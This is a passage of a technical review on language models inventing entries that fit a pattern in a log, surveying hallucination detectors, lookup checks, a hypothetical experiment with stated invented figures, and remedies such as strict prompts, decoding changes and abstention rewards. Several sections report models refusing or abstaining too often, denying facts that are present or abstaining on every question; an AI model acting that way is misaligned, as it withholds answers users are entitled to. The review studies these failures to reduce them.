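In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on errors that varied between samples and errors that didn't. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four models on two sets of factual questions. Tan and colleagues trained their probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) on one set of questions and tested them on the other.

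| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy failed partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors where the sampled answers agreed. The other rows are more informative. Probability did little better than guessing, while the probes still worked fairly well, so the activations contain some information about errors that is missing from the answers.

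Adding a second model helped because different models rarely repeat the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This advantage could disappear when the context is a log, because the second model would get the same orderly lines and might well compute 1261 too.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that confident, repeated errors are common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The instruction-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. When they were sampled again, 68.4% of these errors came back unchanged. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models but 0.51, about chance level, for instruction-trained ones. But Farquhar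 and colleagues' average of 0.790 also came from instruction-trained models, so instruction training doesn't always make semantic entropy useless.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined long answers from four Qwen3 models and found that false claims often came in runs. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on later claims in a run than on the first. Likewise, a model's samples will probably agree even more closely once it has written an invented line for entry 287 into its own copy of the log.

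All these questions were about facts, not patterns. *Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it tested models while adding text to the context over 15 rounds. It reports that relevant additions led to confident, "self-consistent" hallucinations. But for the models with published round-by-round figures, the detector already flagged 80 to 94% of answers after the first addition. From the seventh round on, three models had identical text-similarity scores to four decimal places, which suggests the score no longer depended on their answers. The study is therefore weak evidence that a longer context makes errors more consistent.

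### Attention to the context

If the answers themselves reveal little, a detector might do better by reading the model's internals. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared how much each attention head attends to the context with how much it attends to the model's own new output. (Here "context" means only the text supplied to the model, without its answer.) For each new token, they calculate the head's average attention weight per context token, A(context), and per token of the answer so far, A(new):

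lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ (A(context) + A(new))

The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer. It feeds the averages for all heads (1,024 in Llama-2-7B) into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per head. For training data, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts of the summaries and answers.

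When the researchers supplied the boundaries of the supported and unsupported passages, the detector's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on the kind of task it had trained on and 0.82 to 0.85 on the other kind. In practice, nobody knows these boundaries in advance. When the detector used eight-token windows instead, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.87 on the kind of task it had trained on and 0.66 on the other kind.

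Chuang and colleagues designed the detector for cases where the correct fact is in the context but the model fails to use it. Such a detector would probably classify a fabricated continuation as well grounded, because all the evidence for the pattern is in the log and the heads that extend the pattern have to attend to it there. In off-by-one addition, for example, the function induction heads attended to earlier answers.

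The lookback ratio averages attention over the whole context, so it is the same whether a head attends to the line for entry 287 or to the lines on either side. A detector of missing entries would need to distinguish these cases. The classifier could still learn that certain heads behave differently when a line is missing.

The ratio also depends on context length. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the context and 10% to ten tokens of new output, the ratio is 0.18 for a 400-token context and 0.02 for a 4,000-token context. A classifier trained on short passages could therefore misjudge a long log even if the model used the log in the same way as those passages.

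### Copying heads and stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to separate a model's use of the context from its use of knowledge learned in training. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system supplies documents for the model to use in its answer. They found that hallucinations tended to occur when late feed-forward blocks added too much stored knowledge and the model lost information that its copying heads had found. Their detector computes two scores for each token of the answer:

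- **Context score.** For each selected copying head, the detector takes the 10% of context tokens that get the most attention and averages their final-layer vectors. The score is the similarity between this average and the vector for the current token.
- **Knowledge score.** For each selected feed-forward block, the detector uses the logit lens to read the model's provisional prediction just before and just after the block. The score measures how much the prediction changed.

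It then combines them, with weights α and β fitted to labelled examples, and averages the result over the answer:

hallucination score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

On RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that people had checked against their sources, the better of the method's two versions had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. These scores were about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than those of the best competing method for each model.

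For the log, the two scores could support opposite conclusions. The number 1261 closely resembles the readings around it, so the context score would probably be high and the answer would look grounded. But Lan and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, a feed-forward block is mainly responsible for finding the next item in a sequence. If larger models work similarly, the knowledge score would be high too, and the answer would look like a hallucination. A high knowledge score wouldn't prove that the answer was fabricated, since a legitimate calculation, such as subtracting one reading from another, might also raise it.

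Sun and colleagues restrict their method to cases where the supplied documents are accurate and relevant, so it isn't meant for questions that the documents can't answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) combines this method with semantic entropy, which would add little if every sampled answer were 1261.

### Transfer to new models

A detector that learns a weight for each head may fail on another model, where a head in the same position does something else. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the correlation between the ratios of heads in matching positions was only 0.04.

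Their detector represents the text as a graph, with a node for each token and links that record the attention between tokens. It treats the attention heads in a layer as interchangeable. They trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. The average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probability, 0.515 for Lookback Lens and 0.481 for CHARM, an earlier detector that also uses attention graphs. These scores are well below those of detectors trained and tested on the same model. None of the six models has more than 13 billion parameters.

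Because LEMON keeps a separate link for each pair of tokens, it could in principle detect that an answer drew on the lines for entries 286 and 288 and not on a line for 287. It would need training on examples of missing entries to learn that this suggests a fabricated answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, so its published scores don't show whether it can detect such fabrications.

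### Looking up the entry

For a log with numbered lines, an ordinary program can settle the matter without reading the model at all:

1. Extract every entry number and its reading from the original log.
2. Compare the number of entries with the number of lines, so that a line the program couldn't read doesn't count as missing.
3. Check whether the entry number in the question is on the list. If it isn't, an answer that gives a reading as the log's own is unsupported.
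4. If the number is on the list, compare the model's answer with the recorded reading.

The third step catches "1261" for entry 287, and the fourth catches "713" for entry 150. Both steps work regardless of how confident the model is. The program has to read the original file, because a copy written by the model may contain an invented line. The program could also list every gap in the numbering, the kind of task that many models did badly on in AbsenceBench.

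The check works only if the program can recognize a record and the question identifies one. In free prose, a technician might write that the counter "stood at 1261 on the morning after the storm", which could be the reading for entry 287 even though the number 287 never appears. A user might also ask about "the reading after the storm" instead of giving an entry number. A footnote could give a reading that the main list lacks, or a header could state a rule that implies it. In each case, a simple search would wrongly report that the answer has no support.

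A partial solution for prose is to make the model cite its evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, number the lines of the context and require the model to cite the number of every line that supports its answer, or to return "NA" if the context doesn't contain the answer. Their strictest score counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the cited lines are right. With contexts of 10,000 characters, all the leading models they tested scored at least 98% on questions that required two facts. In longer contexts, this score exposed errors that checking only the answer would have missed, such as incomplete citations.

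If a model cites a line for "1261", a program can check whether that line contains both 287 and 1261. This check matters because the model might cite the lines for entries 286 and 288, which support an estimate but not a claim about what the log contains. If the source is prose, a person or another model still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the answer. Banerjee and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from one of their two sets of real documents, and their pilot test on the other set had only 12 such questions, so we can learn little from their work about how often models cite evidence for something that isn't there.

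### An experiment to isolate the cause

Checking an answer against the log can show that it lacks support, but not that the pattern caused it, because the model might have guessed a number anyway. An experimenter can separate these explanations by testing the model on four kinds of log, in which the readings are either regular or shuffled and the requested entry is either present or absent.

Every log would have 400 lines. When the requested entry is absent, the experimenter would delete its line and add entry 401 at the end to keep the length the same. In the shuffled logs, the entry numbers would stay in order but the readings would be shuffled, which removes the pattern and keeps the same numbers. Each question would get its own log, with a new starting value, step and target entry, because 200 questions about one log wouldn't be independent tests. The instructions would be the same for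 every question and would allow the model to answer that an entry is missing.

The results in the table are invented, with 200 questions in each cell. An answer counts as an error if it states a reading the log doesn't give for that entry. The standard error, in brackets, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ 200), where p is the error rate.

| Readings | Entry present | Entry absent |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4 errors, 2% (1.0 points) | 90 errors, 45% (3.5 points) |
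| Shuffled | 6 errors, 3% (1.2 points) | 50 errors, 25% (3.1 points) |

With these results, the model would make up a reading for a quarter of the missing entries even without a pattern. Regular readings would raise that rate by 20 percentage points (standard error 4.7, 95% confidence interval about 11 to 29). The cells with the entry present show whether shuffling makes a log harder to read in general, and here it makes almost no difference. Subtracting that small difference gives an effect of 21 points, with a standard error of 4.9.

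The experimenter should also record which number the model gives. Suppose the error rate for missing entries was 25% in both kinds of log, but 48 of the 50 errors in the regular logs were the expected item. The pattern would then determine which number the model guessed without making the model more likely to guess. The experimenter should separately count false reports that an entry is missing, because the table leaves them out.

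Regularity can also make a gap easier to notice, so the experiment measures its net effect, which could be smaller than the effect of the model's tendency to continue the pattern. Detecting a small effect would require more questions. With error rates around 35%, a difference of 5 points would equal two standard errors at about 730 questions per cell.

The same four cells can test a detector. A detector that flags missing entries only in the shuffled logs is probably responding to the model's uncertainty. To catch fabricated continuations, it has to distinguish missing entries from present ones in the regular logs, where the model may be equally confident in both cases.

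### When missing entries are rare

In this experiment, half the questions are about missing entries, but in ordinary use the share may be far smaller. Suppose a detector flags 90% of answers about missing entries and wrongly flags 5% of answers about entries that are present. The table shows the results for 10,000 questions if the model always gives a reading.

| Questions about missing entries | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
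|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

If 2% of 10,000 questions are about missing entries, the detector catches 180 of those 200. But it also flags 5% of the other 9,800 answers, which makes 490 false alarms. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

AUROC doesn't show this, because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how common each kind is. Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary use would. For example, about half of the summaries that Chuang and colleagues used contained a hallucination.

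When missing entries are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few errors. If 2% of entries are missing, a detector that catches all of them but has a 5% false-alarm rate would be right in 29% of the cases it flags. A detector that catches 90% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in 65%. For a numbered log, the lookup program can check every answer directly. For prose, a person using the original detector would have to review 670 alarms to find 180 unsupported answers, and would still miss 20.

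## Preventing fabricated continuations

A developer can change the instructions, the text the model reads, the rule that picks each token, or the model itself. Researchers designed most of the remedies for other failures, such as endless loops or answers from outdated memory. None of them tested a remedy by asking a model for the value of a missing item in an orderly sequence, so what follows about the log is partly prediction.

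### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to make things up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of this instruction in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into versions of Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* cut to various lengths, up to each model's limit, and gave four models 30-question quizzes. The standard prompt told the model to give the stated answer or, if there was none, the most logical inference from the text. The strict prompt added that the model must reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up."

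The table gives scores in percent under the standard prompt and then the strict one. Faithfulness is 100% if the model makes nothing up.

| Model | Present facts found | Present facts found at full context | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 89.0 → 72.0 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 99.0 → 97.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 99.0 → 97.0 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
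| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.7 → 78.8 | 68.0 → 67.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |

The strict prompt made GPT-5-mini much more faithful but also led it to deny facts that were in the text, especially at full context. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that part of this gain came from refusing too often, since a refusal counts as faithful. DeepSeek gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point of recall, while Claude gained nothing.

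The strict prompt's value depends on how often users ask about facts that are absent from the context. For GPT-5-mini, it prevented about 16 fabrications per 100 questions about absent facts and lost about 6 correct answers per 100 questions about present ones. If both errors are equally bad, the prompt does more good than harm once more than 28% of questions concern absent facts. At full context, this threshold rises to 50%. If a fabrication is ten times as bad as a false "not mentioned", the 28% threshold drops to about 4%.

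This tests a related failure, because a novel has no regular sequence to extend. Even the strict prompt allows answers that the text implies, and a model could reasonably infer 1261 from the log's 398 orderly lines. It would be better to instruct the model to report only a reading listed for that entry number, say when no such line exists, and label any estimate.

Instructions to abstain also work less well when the context suggests an answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan had replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one, such as "Anne Archer" for the singer Tami Lynn. For both sets, the benchmark counted only abstention as correct.

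Setiawan compared five policies, including a prompt that told the models to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. With this prompt, the models answered at most 1% of the questions whose passages contained no answer. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

| Policy | Answered despite a misleading passage (%) | Answered with good passages (%) |
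|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Told to abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8 | 78.5 |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident answer given without passages | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer given without passages | 14.0 | 54.7 |

The plain instruction suppressed some answers to good passages, and 46% of those answers had been correct. Step-by-step reasoning added little, although thinking had protected Qwen3 models from the effect of their own earlier errors.

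A model that repeats a planted error is faithful to its context, so these errors aren't fabricated continuations. But like the misleading passages, the log points to a particular answer. Setiawan concludes that the instruction prompts the model to check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. A model that treats the lines for entries 286 and 288 as sufficient would pass that check and answer 1261. The last two policies wouldn't help, because a private log isn't in the model's training data. When the model has no confident answer from training, both policies keep the answer based on the context.

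### The input

A developer can also mark gaps in the text before the model reads it. If entry 287 is missing from a numbered log, a program can insert the line "Entry 287: no record". The model would then only have to look up the entry, not infer that it is missing. Gap markers helped models list omissions in AbsenceBench. The program has to know which entries should exist, so the method doesn't work for a missing paragraph in a report.

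Alternatively, the model can use a tool that returns a single record by its number. If the tool returns "no record" for entry 287, the model never sees the readings from which it could compute 1261. Setiawan's models almost always abstained when no passage held the answer, which suggests that even small models would handle an empty result well, though the study didn't test empty results. The tool has to match the number exactly, because a search that ranks records by similarity would return entries 286 and 288 and show the model the pattern again.

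The drawback is that a model that sees one record at a time can't use the pattern when it would be useful. It can't detect that the readings rise by 4, estimate a missing one or flag entry 150 as a possible error. An application could offer both the tool and the full log, and use only the tool for questions about what an entry contains.

Requiring the model to cite the line it used, so that a program can check it, adds very little overhead. An answer that legitimately combines several lines, such as an average, needs a looser rule.

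Shorter histories often improved agents' results, but deleting text may remove something the agent later needs. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) describes how the agent company Manus reduces this risk. Its agent may drop a web page's content from the context but keeps the address so it can fetch the page again. A log could likewise stay in a file, with only the file's location in the context.

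Ji also reports a case that resembles a fabricated continuation. When Manus's agent reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because its context was full of them. According to Ji, this led to drift, overgeneralization and sometimes hallucination. To counter this, Manus adds small variations to the record of actions and results, such as different templates, alternative phrasing and minor changes in order.

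This engineering report contains no measurements. It doesn't state how many reviews went wrong, whether the hallucinations followed the pattern, or how much the variation helped. The idea fits what researchers know about attention heads that copy from similar positions in earlier text, but a controlled test would require reviewing the same résumés with and without the variation.

Variation can also be expensive. Model providers store their computations for text a model has already processed and charge less to reuse them. Ji lists Claude Sonnet's price as $0.30 per million stored input tokens and $3 per million new ones, so processing a 100,000-token context again would cost 3 cents if it is stored and 30 cents if it is not. Changing one token invalidates the stored computations for everything after it, so Ji also advises developers never to edit earlier entries. A program can follow both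 pieces of advice by varying each entry when it adds it and not changing it afterward.

Varying the log's format would probably do little to prevent a fabricated continuation. The readings would still rise by 4 whether a line began with "Entry 286:" or "Reading no. 286 was", and the inconsistent lines would be harder for a program to check.

Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the context so that the agent can learn from them. This seems to conflict with the running-totals experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which past errors led to more errors. The difference may be that a failed action usually comes with an error message, whereas nothing marked the wrong totals as wrong. An agent that has invented a line for entry 287 should therefore get an explicit correction, because otherwise the invented line looks like real data.

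### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty makes a program less likely to pick tokens that have already appeared. In the most common form, which Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found in HuggingFace, vLLM, llama.cpp and twelve other programs, the new score z′ of such a token depends on its old score z and a strength θ:

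z′ = z ÷ θ if z is zero or more, and z × θ if z is negative

A strength of 1 leaves scores unchanged. *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives 1.2 as a standard value, which lowers a score of 18 to 15.

A repetition penalty can stop a loop, such as when a model keeps writing "apple" after the text it is copying has ended. *VideoSTF* (2026) reports that in tests on models that describe videos, a penalty of 1.3 cut the repetition rate from 61% to 10%, but the descriptions matched the videos less well.

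A rising sequence is different, because each item is new. Suppose every number is a single token and the program penalizes tokens from the prompt as well as the output. The number 1261 appears nowhere in the log, so the penalty doesn't lower its score. For entry 150, the penalty makes the failure more likely. It lowers the score of the correct reading, 702, which is already in the log, but not the score of the expected item, 713, which is new. If the penalty cuts the score of 702 from 18 to 15, then 713 becomes the more probable token with any score above 15, even though 702 may have been up to 20 times as probable before the penalty.

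Many models split longer numbers into smaller tokens, such as single digits. All ten digits appear early in the log, so the penalty would lower every digit's score. It still couldn't distinguish a copied reading from an invented one.

Penalties also damage text in which repetition is correct. Hollows had a model write JSON data to match 200 real specifications. JSON requires many repeated brackets, commas and quotation marks, and a penalty of 1.3 reduced the share of valid results from 97% to 23%. With a penalty of 1.1, the share was still 95.5%, so a mild penalty did little harm on this task.

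The same setting also has different effects on different models. Adding a constant to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes which scores are positive and how much the penalty lowers them. Hollows compared runs of the same model with such a shift and found that 58 to 96% of the tokens differed at a penalty strength of 1.3. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities removes this problem, but it suppresses repetition less at the same strength. It also restored the rate of valid JSON to 97%.

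*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repetition penalty of 1.3 changed a Gemma 4 model's refusal from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus", because the model had already used the standard wording. A model that has to report several missing entries needs to repeat the same sentence for each one, and a strong penalty would make that harder.

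### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding makes a model rely more on the supplied text and less on its memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the context and once with only the question. They then combine the two scores:

new score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

The strength α is 0 for ordinary decoding, and the paper uses 0.5 or 1. In its example, an article says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model answers "two" from memory. "Two" has a high score without the article, so the subtraction lowers its score.

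Context-aware decoding helped most when the context contradicted the model's memory. When passages contained a substituted answer, it raised the share of questions that LLaMA-30B answered according to the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models. On these models, the method improved scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted real facts but reduced them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages.

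On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. When the model already knows the answer, that answer has a high score even without the passage, so subtracting that score penalizes the answer. Asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary decoding, but answered "Zooey Rice", the character's full name, with context-aware decoding.

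For the missing entry, the method would probably strengthen the wrong signal. The number 1261 comes from the log, not from the model's memory. Suppose that with the log, the model gives 1261 a probability of 0.9 and "no such entry" a probability of 0.1. Without the log, it has no reason to pick 1261 and gives it 0.0001, but it gives "no such entry" 0.5. With α = 1, each answer's new weight is the square of its probability with the log, divided by its probability without it:

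- 1261: 0.9² ÷ 0.0001 = 8,100
- No such entry: 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 0.02

The odds in favour of 1261 rise from 9:1 to about 400,000:1. The probabilities are invented, but the odds would rise whenever the log raises the probability of 1261 more than that of "no such entry".

Without the log, 702 and 713 are about equally improbable answers for entry 150, so the method mostly amplifies whichever difference in probability already exists with the log. If 702 is 1.5 times as probable as 713, it becomes 2.25 times as probable, but if 713 is more probable, the error becomes more likely.

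*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), another version of this method, has the same weakness. It compares the model with a copy in which the attention heads that retrieve information from the context are masked. This amplifies whatever those heads contribute, including the information needed to extend the pattern.

Another comparison, which keeps the passage but reverses the instruction so that the model is told to ignore it, might help. Lee and colleagues added this comparison, and their combined method gained 7.2 points on passages that contradicted real facts and 0.8 on ordinary ones. When the passage lacked the answer and the model had been told to reply "unknown" in such cases, it did so 50.0% of the time, up from 44.1%.

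For the log, a developer could compare the model's probabilities under the instruction "report only listed readings" with those under "estimate any missing reading". The expected item should be probable under both, but "no such entry" should be probable only under the first, so the contrast would favour "no such entry". Nobody has reported testing this. It would require access to the model's probabilities and a second computation for every token. Lee and colleagues' method needs three computations per token and takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

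All these decoding methods can interfere with in-context learning. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every label or format that the worked examples contain, and context-aware decoding strengthens whatever pattern the examples suggest, good or bad. Because the methods don't change the model's weights, a developer can turn them off for tasks that need in-context learning.

### Training with less copying

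*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAPAX, a training method that reduces copying. HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. For example, if a piece of code has already contained "public static", the model gets no reward for predicting "static" after the next "public". This removes much of the incentive to form induction heads.

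Şahin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX ignored 31.7%. The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing a repeated string of random tokens. The choice of which tokens to ignore mattered more than their number. Early in training, the HAPAX model copied with 13.3% accuracy, while a model that ignored the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, almost as high as the ordinary model.

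The HAPAX model kept some in-context learning. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that none of the examples contained the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. The ordinary model had apparently gained some of its points by copying answers from the examples, which lowered its score when those answers were wrong. This is the most encouraging part of the result for preventing fabricated continuations, because false induction heads also copy answers from similar examples.

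The HAPAX model did worse on nearly all tasks whose answer had to come from the context and where the difference was statistically significant. It also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, in which names and phrases often recur. After 5,000 steps its loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model that ignored random tokens.

HAPAX might make a model worse at reporting readings from the log without stopping it from extending the log. Reporting a listed reading requires copying, but producing 1261 requires inferring a rule, which is much closer to the kind of in-context learning that survived HAPAX training. The researchers didn't test sequences like the one in the log, and their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

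### Switching off neurons and heads

A developer can disable some parts of a model instead of retraining it. Disabling GPT-J's false induction heads undid more than a third of the harm from wrong labels with few side effects, but other parts that support repetition also have useful functions.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) compared several such parts in Llama-3.1-8B. This model has 458,752 neurons, which are small units inside its feed-forward blocks. The researchers looked for repetition neurons, which become more active when the model starts to repeat itself. They then tested how well the model could learn from ten examples to recognize a pattern, such as the alternation in "X H X H". The table shows the drop in the percentage of patterned sequences that the model recognized, given in percentage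 points as a range over five tasks.

| Parts switched off | Loss |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 1.5–7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38–68 |
| The 3% of heads that score highest as induction heads | 53–77 |

All three interventions made the model's output less repetitive, but only removing the middle-layer neurons did so without severely impairing its ability to learn from examples. Removing these neurons lowered translation quality by less than 1 point on a standard scale, compared with up to 12 points for neurons in the last layers.

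Part of the loss in the table may reflect a shift in the model's preferred label, because the same interventions often made it better at recognizing sequences with no pattern. But these gains were much smaller than the losses. It seems a model can't lose most of its ability to follow patterns without also losing the ability to learn from examples.

Lazaridis and colleagues made smaller edits to the weights of four Gemma 4 models and tested them on lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Each "Volans" after the repetition began was a fabricated continuation, because it fitted the pattern but was false.

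The edits changed one or two neurons in the smallest model, three in the next, and 1,062 in the largest. In the fourth model, which uses only some of its feed-forward components for each token, the edits disabled three of those components. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, the number of responses with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. Scores on general benchmarks didn't drop significantly, but these benchmarks didn't include a test of in-context learning like Doan and colleagues' test.

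Lazaridis and colleagues point out that a response without a loop can still be incomplete or wrong. When they allowed the two larger models to write more, the remaining failures shifted towards long cycles in which the model kept revising a fact it couldn't recall. The edits removed repeated answers but couldn't supply the missing ones. They also targeted repeated items, so there is little reason to expect them to affect a sequence that rises by 4.

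### Rewarding abstention

Training can also make "the log has no entry 287" a more attractive answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. If the model's attempts are right with probability p, then:

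expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 0.5, so training favours abstaining on questions the model gets wrong more than half the time.

In this formula, p is the rate at which the grader accepts the model's answers, not the model's confidence in them, so the method is promising for the log. If the training data includes logs with missing lines and the grader always marks "1261" as wrong, p is 0 for those questions and training favours abstention, even if the model was confident at first. If the data contains only obscure questions about the world, the model may learn to abstain on those and still answer "1261" for the log.

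Rewarding models for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers, but it can also make them abstain too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward for answering "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it abstained on 41.0% of the questions. With the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on everything. The method failed on open-ended questions because the model answered "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost no chance to reward it.

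A model that always abstains is hard to retrain with the same method. Many of these methods compare each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If every answer is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the comparison favors no answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several research groups have run into an "abstention trap" or vanishing training signals.

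One response is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, estimates how often the model can answer each question and adjusts the reward based on that estimate. A lower limit on the estimate keeps the agent from giving up too early on hard questions. Missing entries don't require an estimate, because a program can check whether the log contains a reading.

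How a model abstains also matters. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline first, then name the missing information or ask for it. Asked about entry 287, a model trained this way could say that the entry is missing and still offer 1261, labelled as an estimate.

The main obstacle is getting suitable training data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) show one way to produce it. They took 100 legal questions, removed the passage that answered each one, and added ten other passages. They then trained reward models, which score another model's answers, to rate abstentions above attempted answers in these cases. The training improved the scoring, but the results depended heavily on balancing the lengths of good and bad answers. They didn't use the reward models to train a question-answering model.

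Franzone and colleagues' method would need one change to work for fabricated continuations. They also removed all passages on the same topic as the missing one, so that no related text could supply the answer. Training data for logs has to keep the neighbouring lines, because they lead the model to the wrong answer. The data should also include complete logs, so that the model doesn't learn to say that existing entries are missing, and requests to continue a sequence, for which 1261 is the right answer. Without those requests, a model might stop inventing entry 287 only because it had stopped extending patterns altogether.
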